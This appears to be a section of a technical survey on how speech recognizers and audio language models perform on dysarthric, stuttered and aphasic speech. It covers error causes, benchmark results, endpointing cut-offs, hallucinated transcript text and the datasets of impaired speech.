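### Distorted, merged and missing sounds

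A dysarthric speaker's "s" may sound halfway to "sh". Few sounds in the training data resemble it, so the encoder may turn it into a vector that fits neither sound, and the recognizer may write "ship" for "sip". Training on more recordings of such speech could correct this, as long as the speaker's "sh" still sounds different from their "s".

Merged sounds are a harder problem. If someone pronounces /t/ like /d/, "tie" and "die" sound the same, and training can't teach a recognizer to tell them apart by sound alone. A missing consonant can also turn one word into another, as when "pin" loses its /p/ and becomes "in".

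Dysarthria affects some sounds less than others. *Multilingual Dysarthric Speech Assessment Using Universal Phone Recognition* (2026) compared phonemes (the sounds that distinguish one word from another) across levels of severity in several languages. Vowels such as /a/, /i/ and /u/ and nasal sounds made with the lips, such as /m/, were among those that changed least, probably because they need only simple, stable movements. A recognizer should therefore make fewer errors on "moon" than on "sticks".

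Muthu, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Speech Condition Effects in Dysarthric ASR*, examined where in a recognizer the errors begin. They used recordings from 44 Mandarin speakers with dysarthria and made two synthetic versions of each sentence, one that imitated the speaker and one in a neutral voice. They ran the recordings and both synthetic versions through Whisper-small and measured the character error rate (CER), which is like WER but counts characters instead of words. They also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify phonemes and the boundaries between them from the encoder's vectors. They scored the predicted boundaries with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed and false boundaries.

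| Version of the sentence | CER of the transcript | Phoneme errors of the probe | Best boundary score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original dysarthric speech | 90.0% | 66% | 0.33 |
| Synthetic, imitating the speaker | 36.5% | 26% | 0.44 |
| Synthetic, neutral voice | 29.6% | 4% | 0.59 |

Each row uses the same words, so difficult vocabulary can't explain the differences. Much of the problem is already present in the encoder, before the decoder chooses any words. It appears there even though Muthu and colleagues trained the probes on the dysarthric speech, which gave the probes an advantage on it. Tones, which distinguish words in Mandarin, added about 7 percentage points to the phoneme error rate for dysarthric speech and 1 point for the neutral voice.

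The boundary scores are less reliable. The reference boundaries came from an automatic aligner trained mainly on typical speech, so some of them are probably wrong for the dysarthric recordings. Synthetic speech is also cleaner than almost any real recording, so the gap between 90.0% and 29.6% overstates the effect of dysarthria. Recordings of typical speakers reading the same sentences would have been a better comparison.

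### Slow and irregular timing

If a speaker takes three times as long as usual to say an average word, the word fills about nine of the encoder's vectors instead of three, and some of those vectors may fall in the middle of a stretched sound or in a pause between syllables. Such sequences are rare in typical speech.

Timing is a particular problem for CTC, which labels every vector. It then merges repeated labels, so a long /s/ becomes a single "s" if all its vectors are labeled "s". But if the recognizer outputs a blank halfway through, "s s _ s t o p" becomes "sstop". A very short or weak consonant may get only blanks and be left out of the text. A decoder that writes text does not have to label each vector, so it can adapt more easily to slow speech, but only if it was trained on some.

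Researchers can isolate the effect of timing by changing the rhythm of a recording and transcribing it again. In *Unsupervised Rhythm and Voice Conversion of Dysarthric to Healthy Speech for ASR*, El Hajal, Hermann and colleagues (2025) converted the rhythm of dysarthric speech in the TORGO dataset to that of typical speech, then transcribed it with a large recognizer that had not been trained on dysarthric speech. The conversion improved recognition most for speakers with more severe dysarthria.

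A follow-up, *Unsupervised Rhythm and Voice Conversion to Improve ASR on Dysarthric Speech* (2025), found a similar benefit for a conventional recognizer trained from scratch. The conversion did not help Whisper-base models already fine-tuned on dysarthric speech, as expected if fine-tuning had already adapted them to the slower rhythm.

Timing is therefore very likely a separate cause of errors, though these experiments don't fully isolate it. Conversion regenerates the audio, which may also remove noise or smooth out distorted sounds. In *The Effectiveness of Time Stretching for Enhancing Dysarthric Speech*, Prananta, Halpern and colleagues (2022) found that simple time stretching and noise removal improved phoneme recognition about as much as a neural network that converted the whole voice, though some of that gain may come from the noise removal.

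### When the decoder relies on likely words

A simple way to describe the choice of a transcript $W$ for audio $X$ is

$$p(W\mid X)\;\propto\; p(X\mid W)\,p(W)$$

Some recognizers score each possible transcript on how well the audio fits the words and how common those words are. Recognizers that generate text don't calculate the two separately, but they learn to balance them in a similar way. When the audio is clear, the correct transcript fits much better than any other. But many transcripts may fit severely dysarthric speech about equally badly, and the recognizer then returns one that is common in its training data.

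Aboeitta, Sharshar and colleagues (2025) compared several designs, each trained on dysarthric speech, in *Bridging ASR and LLMs for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*. HuBERT is an encoder that learns from speech without transcripts, while BART and Vicuna are language models used as decoders. The table shows how four of the designs transcribed "The hotel owner shrugged" and their word error rates on TORGO.

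| Design | Output | WER, trained on TORGO | WER, trained on UA-Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT with CTC | "otl omner shrugg" | 50% | 186% |
| Whisper | "the hotel man" | 38% | 110% |
| HuBERT with BART | "The otel owner shrug" | 30% | 99% |
| Whisper's encoder with Vicuna | "The hotel owner shrugged" | 21% | 88% |

The CTC output contains no correct word, but it is close enough to the sounds that a reader might guess the sentence. Whisper's output is fluent and has a lower error rate, but a reader can't tell that the owner and the shrug are missing. Whisper's decoder is partly a language model, and "the hotel man" looks like the result of relying too much on likely words, so Aboeitta and colleagues seem wrong to attribute Whisper's errors to a lack of linguistic constraints.

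The language models lowered the error rate considerably, but this may be partly because they learned the prompts that TORGO speakers share. Whisper's encoder with Vicuna also reduced the WER on UA-Speech from 40% to 26%. UA-Speech contains only single words, so the decoder had no sentence context to use and most likely learned the word list.

The last column supports this, because even the best design got 88% of words wrong when trained on the other dataset. The switch from single words to TORGO's phrases and sentences could account for some of those errors. Not every language model helped, as HuBERT with GPT-2 had a WER of 55% on TORGO, worse than HuBERT with CTC.

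Models that generate text also do better in tests without any adaptation. Moure and colleagues ran 25 recognizers on 11,218 SAP recordings. Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 14.4%, compared with 39.3% for wav2vec 2.0, an older CTC model. But CTC models are less accurate on typical speech too, so the gap doesn't show that dysarthria affects them disproportionately.

### Unadapted systems, from mild to severe dysarthria

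In *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, Alsayegh and Masood tested four conventional recognizers and four multimodal language models, all commercial, on TORGO's speakers with dysarthria. The language models accept audio as well as text and might use their broader knowledge of language to work out unclear words. The researchers ran all eight systems on September 17 and 18, 2025, with default settings and no adaptation, on 732 recordings of at least three words each. All the recordings came from a head-mounted microphone, and the researchers capped each recording's WER at 100%.

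| System | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssemblyAI | 1.7% | 18.2% | 51.8% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 1.6% | 17.7% | 52.9% |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 2.8% | 21.8% | 64.0% |
| Deepgram Nova-3 Medical | 3.1% | 23.8% | 63.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 17.9% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 1.4% | 25.5% | 66.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.3% | 22.5% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.6% | 31.6% | 68.8% |

These figures are from the revised 2026 version of the study. The December 2025 preprint gave a range of 49.4% to 65.2% for severe dysarthria.

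For the two speakers with mild dysarthria, most systems made about as few errors as good recognizers make on typical speech. For the four with severe dysarthria, every system got more than half the words wrong, and the multimodal models did worse than the two best conventional recognizers. A model developed for medical vocabulary did no better than the standard version, presumably because a medical vocabulary doesn't help with recognizing unclear sounds.

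TORGO is a public dataset, so some of the companies may have trained on it, in which case the error rates for new speakers would be higher. The systems date from September 2025, so the absolute numbers are somewhat out of date, but error rates still increase with severity. In the tests that Moure and colleagues published in May 2026, the most accurate system, Qwen3-ASR, had an overall WER of 13.4%, which mostly reflects speakers with milder impairments. From the mildest to the most severe of five levels, its WER was 4.4%, 11.3%, 35.7%, 47.7% and 73.6%.

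Across the eight systems, Alsayegh and Masood found that 9.9% of transcripts of severe dysarthria were perfect and 27.8% reached the WER cap of 100%. A WER of around 60% therefore doesn't mean that a user has to correct six words in every ten in each transcript.

| Severity | Perfect transcripts | Transcripts at the 100% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 87.2% | 0.6% |
| Moderate | 42.7% | 5.4% |
| Severe | 9.9% | 27.8% |

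WER also varied between speakers within each severity level. Averaged over the systems, it was 49.3% for one speaker with severe dysarthria and 77.5% for another. AssemblyAI's WER was 10.5% for one of the two speakers with moderate dysarthria and 27.5% for the other. Labels such as "moderate" are therefore a poor guide to how well a recognizer will work for a particular person.

Most errors in severe dysarthria were substitutions, but the systems differed in output length. GPT-4o typically returned about a fifth fewer words than the speaker said. It turned "The misguided souls have lost their way" into "The soldiers have lost", which is grammatical but has a different meaning. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to return too many words.

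GPT-4o also transcribed 38 of the 284 recordings of severe dysarthria as fluent text in another language. For example, "Usually minus several buttons" became the Welsh-looking "Lygau mae sawl bacyns". GPT-4o Mini did this 54 times. When the researchers added an instruction to transcribe the English word for word, the number fell to 11 or fewer for each model. GPT-4o's WER fell from 60.1% to 52.9%, and GPT-4o Mini's from 66.0% to about 55%.

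A short instruction worked nearly as well as a long one that described the speech as dysarthric. The Gemini models rarely changed language, and the instructions didn't consistently help them. For moderate dysarthria, the long instruction raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's word error rate from 22.5% to 27.1%.

The instruction stopped GPT-4o from choosing the wrong language, but it didn't make the speech any clearer. Even with the instruction, GPT-4o only matched Whisper.

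### Single words and sentences

The low error rates for mild dysarthria apply only to phrases and sentences. Alsayegh and Masood left out 2,422 of TORGO's recordings, mostly single words and short phrases, so their results don't show how well the same systems would recognize words like "stop" or "lights".

Recognizers can use the surrounding words to identify an unclear one. If a speaker's /k/ sounds like /g/, "coat" on its own could be "goat", but in "it's cold, so wear your coat" the other words make "coat" much more likely. This only works if the recognizer gets the other words right. If it can identify 95% of words by sound, it will get both neighbors of an unclear word right about 90% of the time, but if it can identify only 40%, that falls to 16%. A wrong neighbor may also make the wrong word look more likely. Context should therefore help a lot when dysarthria is mild and very little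 when it is severe.

In *Speech recognition performance disparities between Dutch diverse speaker groups*, Zhang, De Valck and Scharenborg (2026) tested nine recognizers from Google, Microsoft, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI, and three they had trained themselves. Their data included children, teenagers, older adults and non-native speakers from the Netherlands and Flanders, along with one 35-year-old Dutch man with severe dysarthria.

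For the speakers without dysarthria, every recognizer made more errors on sentences of fewer than five words than on somewhat longer ones, and error rates rose again at around 15 words. For the man with dysarthria, sentence length made little difference with 10 of the 12 recognizers, and the other two added large amounts of invented text at every length. Length would be expected to matter little if the surrounding words were too unclear to help the recognizers identify each word, but these results come from only one speaker with dysarthria.

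Older tests found large disparities on short commands. *EasyCall corpus* (2021) tested two commercial recognizers, from Microsoft and IBM, on Italian commands. One had a word error rate (WER) of 61.9% for speakers with dysarthria and 6.6% for typical speakers. The other had rates of 135.3% and 27.4%. *Latent Phrase Matching for Dysarthric Speech* (2023) tested Apple's recognizer on phrases from the same collection and found rates of 53.4% and 8.7%.

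Because the recognizers differ, these results can't show how much worse recognition is for single words than for phrases. A fair comparison would have the same people say the same words alone and in sentences, and use one current recognizer for both. Developers of voice commands can make up for the missing context by limiting the recognizer to the commands the device accepts. If there are only twenty, the recognizer chooses among twenty possibilities rather than the whole language.

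### Newer versions can be worse

All 12 recognizers in the Dutch study had a WER above 75% on the speech of the man with dysarthria, including the best, Whisper large-v3. Google's Chirp 2 was the most accurate on all four test sets without dysarthria, but the least accurate on his speech because it added so many words he hadn't said. Someone with severe dysarthria who chose a recognizer by its general ranking could therefore end up with the worst one.

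Zhang, De Valck and Scharenborg also tested Microsoft's Dutch and Flemish recognizers in June 2024 and again in July 2025. They compared five groups: native children, native teenagers, native older adults, non-native children and non-native adults. Each group had four kinds of recordings (reading aloud and talking to a machine, each in Dutch and Flemish), which made 20 comparisons.

The Dutch recognizer had become worse in 19 of the 20, while the Flemish one had hardly changed. The disparities by age, gender and regional accent stayed about the same in both. The Dutch recognizer's gap between non-native adults and native teenagers narrowed in three of the four kinds of recordings, even though its overall accuracy fell.

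The comparison over time did not include the man with dysarthria, so it can't show whether Microsoft's updates helped or harmed people like him. It does show that a company can release a recognizer that is less accurate for all of these groups. Other updates improved accuracy. Chirp 2 did much better than Google's earlier system, and Whisper large-v3 did better than large-v2 on the man's speech. The best published error rates for dysarthric speech fell greatly between 2008 and 2023, but a user can't assume that the next update to a particular product will be an improvement.

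A recognizer's settings can matter as much as its version. Joining short recordings from speakers without dysarthria into long files lowered Whisper large-v2's WER by an average of 12.2 percentage points, presumably because its decoder had more context. The same change lowered large-v3's WER by 4.1 points. But with one combination of settings, large-v3 produced so much invented text on the long Dutch files that its WER exceeded 100%.

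### Is a lack of training data the whole cause?

A common explanation for these disparities is that recognizers have had too little dysarthric speech to learn from. If that were the whole cause, enough recordings would eventually close the gap. The alternative is that some speech no longer contains enough information to identify the words. For a single word $w$, the lowest error rate that any recognizer could achieve is

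$$E_{\min}=1-\mathbb{E}_X\left[\max_w p(w\mid X)\right]$$

where $X$ is everything the recognizer receives, including the surrounding words, and $p(w\mid X)$ is the true probability of each word given that information. If "tie" and "die" sound identical and are equally likely, even a perfect recognizer will be wrong half the time. More training data can bring a recognizer closer to this limit but can't take it any lower.

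There is good evidence that missing training data accounts for much of the disparity. Moure and colleagues fine-tuned an audio-language model on SAP recordings, and its WER for speakers outside the training data fell from 13.9% to 6.7%. They conclude that such models did poorly because their training data lacked similar speech, not because of a fundamental limitation. They are probably right about most SAP speakers. But sentences shared between training and test speakers may have inflated the gain, and SAP's many mildly impaired speakers strongly influence the average.

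Human listeners also often fail to understand severely dysarthric speech. *DyPCL* (2025) reports that the intelligibility of 15 UA-Speech speakers with dysarthria ranges from 2% to 95%, with three speakers below 10%. A listener who has never met the speaker is in much the same position as an unadapted recognizer, because neither has learned how that person pronounces words. Low intelligibility therefore doesn't mean that no recognizer could understand those three speakers.

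Zhang, de Groot and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparing Human and Automatic Recognition of Dutch Dysarthric Continuous Speech* that listeners' errors aren't a reliable measure of how accurately recognizers can transcribe dysarthric speech. For one person with severe dysarthria, both the human listeners and three unadapted recognizers averaged word error rates above 70%. After the researchers fine-tuned recognizers on that person's speech, the rate fell to a little over 23%, so the recordings must have contained a lot of information that the listeners couldn't use.

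Familiarity also helps human listeners. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026) describes a Czech speaker with dysarthria and a tracheostomy, a surgical opening in the windpipe. Eight strangers transcribed 25 recordings with an average character error rate (CER) of 118%. Four of the speaker's assistants averaged 71%, and the best reached 42%. That assistant knew what the speaker was likely to say and was used to listening to them without seeing them.

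A CER of 42% from such an experienced listener suggests that training data isn't the whole cause. An experiment by Muthu and colleagues also suggests this. They fine-tuned one layer of Whisper-small on dysarthric speech, and the CER for new speakers fell from about 90% to 69%. Adapting all 12 layers lowered it only slightly more. The same fine-tuning also reduced the CER for the neutral synthetic voice from 30% to 18%, so part of the gain wasn't specific to dysarthria. However, the model is small and its decoder stayed fixed, so a larger one might have learned more from the same recordings.

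None of these results shows how much information is missing. The 23% that remained in the Dutch experiment could come from words that sound identical, from too few recordings, or from a model that made poor use of them. Recordings from other people may also be of limited use, because two speakers with severe dysarthria can distort the same word in different ways. A lack of suitable training data is enough to explain most of the remaining disparity for mild dysarthria, but it probably explains only part of it for severe dysarthria.

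One could estimate the limit by adding recordings from the same speaker until the error rate stopped falling, then repeating the test with a larger model. If both models leveled off at the same error rate, lost information would be the likely reason. The limit would apply only to recognition from audio. The Czech speaker's other assistants normally relied on seeing the speaker and checking what they had understood, and a recognizer could also use a camera or ask the speaker to confirm a word.

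## Stuttering, long pauses and invented text

Many people who stutter or have aphasia pronounce most sounds clearly, so recognizers' errors on their speech often come from timing. The speaker pauses for longer than the system is designed to handle, or says part of a word several times. A voice assistant may then act on half a command, or a dictated message may fill up with stray syllables. Some recognizers also transcribe silence as sentences that nobody said.

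### Cut off in the middle of a command

In the survey by Lea and colleagues, 36 of 59 respondents said they did not use voice assistants more because the assistants cut them off, which was the most common reason given. Of the 57 who had been cut off, 44 thought the assistant had treated a pause or block as the end of the command. One respondent said that having to rush made their speech worse, which presumably makes another cutoff more likely. Some phones let users hold down a button while they speak, and all 27 respondents who had used a device with this option called it useful.

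Lea and colleagues also recorded 91 people who stutter, each saying 121 assistant commands in their own words. A speech-language pathologist graded the stuttering as mild (up to 5% of words), moderate (6–20%) or severe (more than 20%). The researchers used the first 50 speakers to adjust Apple's system and the other 41, all with moderate or severe stuttering, to test it.

Apple's endpointer continuously estimates how likely the user is to have finished speaking, based on the length of the silence and the words so far. It stops listening once the estimate passes a threshold. The standard threshold cuts off 3% of utterances from the general population, but it cut off 23.8% from the 41 test speakers. It cut off more than half of the utterances from seven of them. People who blocked more often were also cut off more often, with a correlation of 0.64.

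Raising the threshold requires no new model. Lea and colleagues chose three higher values, each meant to limit cut-offs to about 3% of utterances at one level of severity, and tested all three on the same 41 people.

| Threshold chosen for | Utterances cut off | Median delay after speech | Delay exceeded 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| General population | 23.8% | 0.45 s | 1.27 s |
| Mild stuttering | 4.9% | 1.67 s | 2.75 s |
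| Moderate stuttering | 2.5% | 2.19 s | 3.17 s |
| Severe stuttering | 0.8% | 3.10 s | 3.84 s |

The first 1.2 seconds of extra delay removed about four fifths of the cutoffs, and another 1.4 seconds removed most of the rest. But three seconds is a long wait after every command for someone who rarely blocks, which is a good reason to let each user choose the delay. The test used finished recordings, so it couldn't show whether people would mistake the longer silence for a failure and start repeating themselves.

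Detectors that check for a complete thought should help when a block comes in the middle of a phrase. They help less when the words before the block already form a complete command, as in "play some jazz … in the kitchen". Apple's standard endpointer used cues from the words and still cut off almost a quarter of the utterances.

Long pauses can also make a service stop transcribing a recording early. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial services on interviews with people with aphasia and a control group. Microsoft's default mode stopped at long silences and had a WER of 79%. A continuous mode, which continues through silences, brought the rate close to those of the other services. Auditors who used only the default mode could have blamed the high error rate on poor recognition of aphasic speech.

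User reports suggest that the problem persists. In *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs* (2026), about 42% of the people who stutter said they don't use voice-based AI tools. Among those who do, a common complaint was that assistants stop listening during blocks, repetitions and long pauses. Some of these complaints may be about older versions of the assistants, and a survey can't show how often current endpointers fail.

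### Repetitions that become extra words

Lea and colleagues measured Apple's speech recognizer separately from the endpointer. They compared its output with what the speaker meant to say, so a repeated word counted as an error even if the recognizer transcribed it correctly. They also ran the output through a language-understanding model to test whether an assistant would have responded correctly.

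| Stuttering | Speakers | Mean WER | Median WER | Wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 25 | 4.8% | 2.4% | 4.9% |
| Moderate | 44 | 13.6% | 8.5% | 7.3% |
| Severe | 22 | 49.2% | 47.0% | 18.4% |

The study had no control group, but the rate for mild stuttering is close to the 5% that companies have reported for typical users. For severe stuttering, the assistant would still have chosen the right action for more than 80% of commands, so WER overstates how badly the recognizer handles commands.

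Among the 41 test speakers, 80.9% of the errors were inserted words and 1.6% were deletions. Word error rate (WER) correlated most strongly with repeated parts of words (0.85), followed by repeated whole words (0.60). A repeated syllable can sound like a separate word, as when "vocabulary" was transcribed as "vocab cab Cavaleri". Prolongations and blocks had no significant correlation with WER. Prolongations add far fewer extra words than repetitions because a stretched sound is still the right sound.

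The researchers then changed how the decoder chooses a transcript. In simplified form, it picks the words $W$ with the highest score for the audio $X$:

$$\text{score}(W)=\log p(X\mid W)+\alpha\log p(W)-\beta\,|W|$$

Here $|W|$ is the number of words, $\alpha$ is the weight given to common word sequences and $\beta$ is a penalty for each word. Lea and colleagues raised both $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which lowered the mean WER for the 41 test speakers from 25.4% to 12.4%. With a larger $\beta$, a stray "be" before "become" has to match the audio much better to be included in the transcript.

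A second change removed fillers from the finished text, along with any repeated word or phrase whose repetition a language model scored as unlikely, so "we had had many discussions" would keep both uses of "had". This change alone lowered the WER to 18.1%. Together, the two changes lowered it to 9.9%, and wrong actions fell from 10.4% to 5.4%.

These are large gains from small adjustments. For comparison, five years of general improvements to Apple's recognizer, from 2017 to 2022, reduced the WER for all 91 speakers from 29.5% to 19.9%. But assistant commands are fairly predictable, and a larger $\alpha$ could increase errors on rare words such as names. It could also increase errors when the sounds are unclear, as in severe dysarthria, where a decoder may already rely too much on likely words. The cleanup can also remove intended repetitions, such as "so so happy".

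Newer recognizers still have trouble with repetitions. In *What Counts as an Error?*, Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026) ran 11 openly available models without fine-tuning on 3,430 recordings of interviews with people who stutter. Measured against the intended words, NVIDIA's Canary-1B-v2 had the lowest WER, at 13.9%, and Whisper large-v3 was next at 16.1%. When one speaker repeated parts of "the therapy", Canary produced "I had the tape, the tape, the repeat." Prolongations were again the easiest kind of stuttering for the best models.

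The 13.9% can't be compared directly with Apple's 9.9%, because interviews are less predictable than commands. The test also had no fluent control group, so it doesn't measure a disparity. It does show that a strong recent recognizer gets about one word in seven wrong on this kind of speech.

Toyin and colleagues matched clinical labels for the type of stuttering to FluencyBank Timestamped, a dataset with both a verbatim and an intended transcript of each recording. Another well-known dataset, SEP-28k, labels stuttering events in podcasts. In *Whisper in Focus*, Ameer (2023) used SEP-28k to train a model to classify types of disfluency rather than transcribe speech.

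Labels in datasets of stuttered speech can be wrong in ways that are hard to detect. In the Apple recordings, annotators guessed the intended words from context without checking with the speakers, and sometimes confused repeated sounds with prolonged ones. *Cripping AI* (2026) adds that a person can sound fluent by replacing every word they would block on. A recognizer may transcribe that person perfectly even though they had to avoid the words they wanted to say.

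### Text nobody said

During a long silence, a decoder that writes text has little audio to constrain it and may produce text that is common in its training data. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) studied this in OpenAI's Whisper, using recordings of 437 people with and without aphasia from AphasiaBank, a research collection of interviews.

The researchers ran each short segment through Whisper twice in April and May 2023. They checked the two transcripts by hand if these differed by several words and were longer than the correct transcript. This method misses any sentence that Whisper invented identically both times, so the rates below are minimums.

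| | Aphasia | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Segments | 5,335 | 7,805 |
| Average length | 15.5 s | 7.8 s |
| Average number of words | 12 | 16 |
| Share of the audio without speech | 41% | 15% |
| Segments with invented text | 1.7% | 1.2% |

The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.019), although that test appears to treat segments from the same person as independent. Matching the groups on age, education and other characteristics gave similar rates, 1.8% and 1.1%. The gap is wider per word spoken, with about 1.4 segments containing invented text per 1,000 words for people with aphasia and about 0.75 for the control group.

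Pauses explain some of this, but probably less than the difference in silence suggests. In a regression that included both pauses and diagnosis, the 26-point difference in silence corresponded to about 28% higher odds of invented text. Aphasia corresponded to 44% higher odds, though this was not significant at the 5% level. Within the aphasia group, segments with invented text were 42.4% silent on average and the others 40.6%, so silence is a weak predictor of which segments will contain invented text.

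Of the 312 transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something that Koenecke and colleagues classified as harmful:

- 19% included violence, sexual content or stereotypes. In one, a speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, and Whisper added that he had killed a number of people.
- 13% included made-up names, relationships or health conditions.
- 8% imitated a video presenter or referred to a website, for example by adding "Thank you for watching!" to a retelling of Cinderella.

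Much of the rest repeated words the person had said. Invented sentences often follow an accurate transcript, so a reader has no reason to doubt them.

The researchers ran the 187 affected segments through Whisper again in December 2023, after OpenAI had updated it, and found invented text in 12. In the spring, Whisper had invented text in 312 of 374 runs on the same segments, so the drop is too large to be chance. Nine of the 12 segments came from people with aphasia.

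Services from five other companies invented nothing comparable on those 187 segments. That comparison was biased against Whisper, because the researchers had selected segments where it failed. But Mei and colleagues searched transcripts from all six services and also found invented text only in Whisper's. Of 56 confirmed cases, 53 were in transcripts of people with aphasia. The odds of invented text were about 4.5 times as high for them as for the control group, even after accounting for pauses. Although the study appeared in June 2026, its transcripts date from October 2023, before the update.

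Invented text is no longer a problem specific to OpenAI, although Koenecke and colleagues considered it so at the time. In the Dutch tests described earlier, Google's Chirp 2 added large amounts of text when transcribing a man with severe dysarthria.

The downloadable versions of Whisper also still have the problem. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) tested several of them on 1,810 clips of music, room noise and other sounds without speech, and they wrote sentences anyway. Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) reported a rate of 40.3% for Whisper large-v3, as cited in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues,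 2026) measured 86.9% on another set of sounds. Neither rate applies to a conversation with pauses, where most of the audio is speech.

Developers can reduce invented text considerably. Aparin and colleagues altered the encoder's internal signals associated with it, which lowered its rate from 86.9% to 27.3% with a small loss of accuracy on speech. *CrisperWhisper* (2024), a version of Whisper trained to transcribe every sound, produced no harmful inventions on the AphasiaBank recordings that Koenecke and colleagues had identified. It got stuck in a loop on 10 of them, which its developers fixed by deleting words that supposedly lasted less than 50 milliseconds. Tests of current commercial services on aphasic speech would be more informative than further tests on music and noise.

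### Which transcript is right

*Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs* found that people who stutter generally considered transcripts of what they meant to say, without repetitions and fillers, more useful than verbatim ones. Speech-language pathologists preferred verbatim transcripts, which they use for assessment and planning therapy. Mei and colleagues showed six people with aphasia several versions of a sentence, and all six chose the version with the most removed. In *STEAMROLLER* (2026), which describes a system for repairing stuttered speech, two thirds of the participants said stuttering made them harder to understand. A third wanted to see the original alongside the repaired version.

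Some people who stutter want transcripts to keep their repetitions. Participants in *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation* (2026) valued verbatim transcripts because stuttering is part of their identity and because the transcripts can teach others about it. One participant thought captions that mark stuttering would help listeners follow along. But participants also wanted a smoothed version for smart speakers and dictation. Whether to keep repetitions therefore depends largely on what the transcript is for, and the same person may want both kinds.

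The choice can change which recognizer looks best. Toyin and colleagues scored the same outputs against both transcripts:

| Recognizer | Decoding | WER, intended | WER, verbatim |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Canary-1B-v2 | Writes text | 13.9% | 22.0% |
| Whisper large-v3 | Writes text | 16.1% | 25.0% |
| NVIDIA Fast Conformer | CTC | 25.6% | 25.5% |
| NVIDIA Conformer CTC | CTC | 27.4% | 17.2% |

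NVIDIA's Conformer CTC ranked first of the 11 models for verbatim transcripts but fifth for intended ones. Toyin and colleagues conclude that models with text-generating decoders are better at intended transcription and that CTC models are better at verbatim transcription. This fits how the two types work, but the pattern is weak, because Canary and Whisper, which have text-generating decoders, beat all but one of the CTC models even on verbatim transcripts. A clinic should therefore test individual models instead of choosing by type.

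The choice of transcript can also change the measured disparity. The next table uses results from Mei and colleagues, averaged over recordings. The "full" transcripts keep fillers, fragments and repetitions, which the "cleaned" ones omit.

| Service | Transcript | Aphasia | Control | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rev AI | Full | 78% | 42% | 36 points | 1.9 |
| Rev AI | Cleaned | 19% | 10% | 9 points | 1.9 |
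| Whisper | Full | 57% | 32% | 25 points | 1.8 |
| Whisper | Cleaned | 23% | 10% | 13 points | 2.3 |

Cleaning the transcripts reduces the difference between the groups by three quarters for Rev AI and by half for Whisper. The ratio between the groups stays the same for Rev AI but rises for Whisper. Nearly all of Rev AI's improvement comes from removing fillers such as "um", so its rate on the full transcripts mostly reflects how the scoring treats fillers.

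With cleaned transcripts and errors pooled over all words, the six services had error rates of 12–17% for people with aphasia and 6–9% for the control group. The average rate ranged from 11.7% for anomic aphasia, a mild type that mainly affects finding words, to 30.5% for global aphasia, the most severe. Matching the groups shrank the gaps from 6–9 percentage points to 1–5, though Mei and colleagues report that it did not change their findings. The matching criteria included the number of words in each recording, which probably selected for people with milder aphasia, so the smaller gaps likely understate the disparity.

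Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger (2026), in *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable*, tried to separate real errors from differences in transcription style. They measured the share of intended words missing from the output and treated the rest of the WER as style. By this measure, about 60% of Whisper's WER on AMI, a set of recorded meetings, was style. But an invented sentence adds words without removing any, so this method would count it as style. The method needs a separate check for invented text before anyone uses it on aphasic speech.

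Wagner and colleagues also built a version of Whisper that keeps or omits disfluencies depending on a tag at the start of the decoder's input. Training only the tags, on English recordings, raised the model's F1 score for transcribing disfluencies in German from 10% to 79%. Whisper could evidently already recognize many of these disfluencies, and users only lacked a way to request them.

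## Recording impaired speech for training and testing

Training a recognizer on impaired speech requires transcribed recordings, and until recently there were very few. From 2008 to 2023, according to Hasegawa-Johnson and colleagues, the largest widely available English collection of dysarthric speech with a standard test was UA-Speech, which has 22 hours from 16 people. LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, has 960 hours from 1,100 people. Google's Project Euphonia and the Speech Accessibility Project (SAP) have since recorded far more impaired speech. But only Google's researchers can use the full Euphonia collection, and most of the SAP recordings that clinicians have rated are easy to understand.

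### UA-Speech and TORGO

Each speaker in UA-Speech read 765 single words, including repetitions. Zhong, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Personalized Federated Learning for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, count 103 hours of audio from 16 speakers with dysarthria and 13 typical speakers. About 27 hours remained after they removed the typical speakers and silence. The speakers with dysarthria fall into four groups by intelligibility, from "very low" to "high".

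Papers give different numbers of speakers with dysarthria in UA-Speech. *DyPCL* reports 15, Zhong and colleagues report 16, and Hasegawa-Johnson and colleagues give 16 in one place and 19 in another. Two studies that report results on UA-Speech may therefore not have tested the same people.

TORGO is smaller but more varied. Its 15 speakers recorded 13.5 hours of single words and sentences, containing 1,573 distinct words. It also includes measurements of how the speakers moved to form the sounds.

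UA-Speech and TORGO both have a fair amount of speech per person. UA-Speech has between 0.7 and 1.5 hours of training audio for each speaker with dysarthria, which makes it useful for studying how to adapt a recognizer to one person. Both collections have so few speakers that they are much less useful for predicting how well a recognizer will work for someone new. Researchers can test how a recognizer handles sentences only with TORGO.

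### Project Euphonia

Google started Project Euphonia to improve recognition of impaired speech. *Disordered Speech Data Collection* (MacDonald, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) reported a million recordings from over 1,000 people, totaling more than 1,300 hours. By February 2025, the collection had grown to over 1.5 million recordings from about 3,000 people (Martin, MacDonald and colleagues, 2025, *Project Euphonia*).

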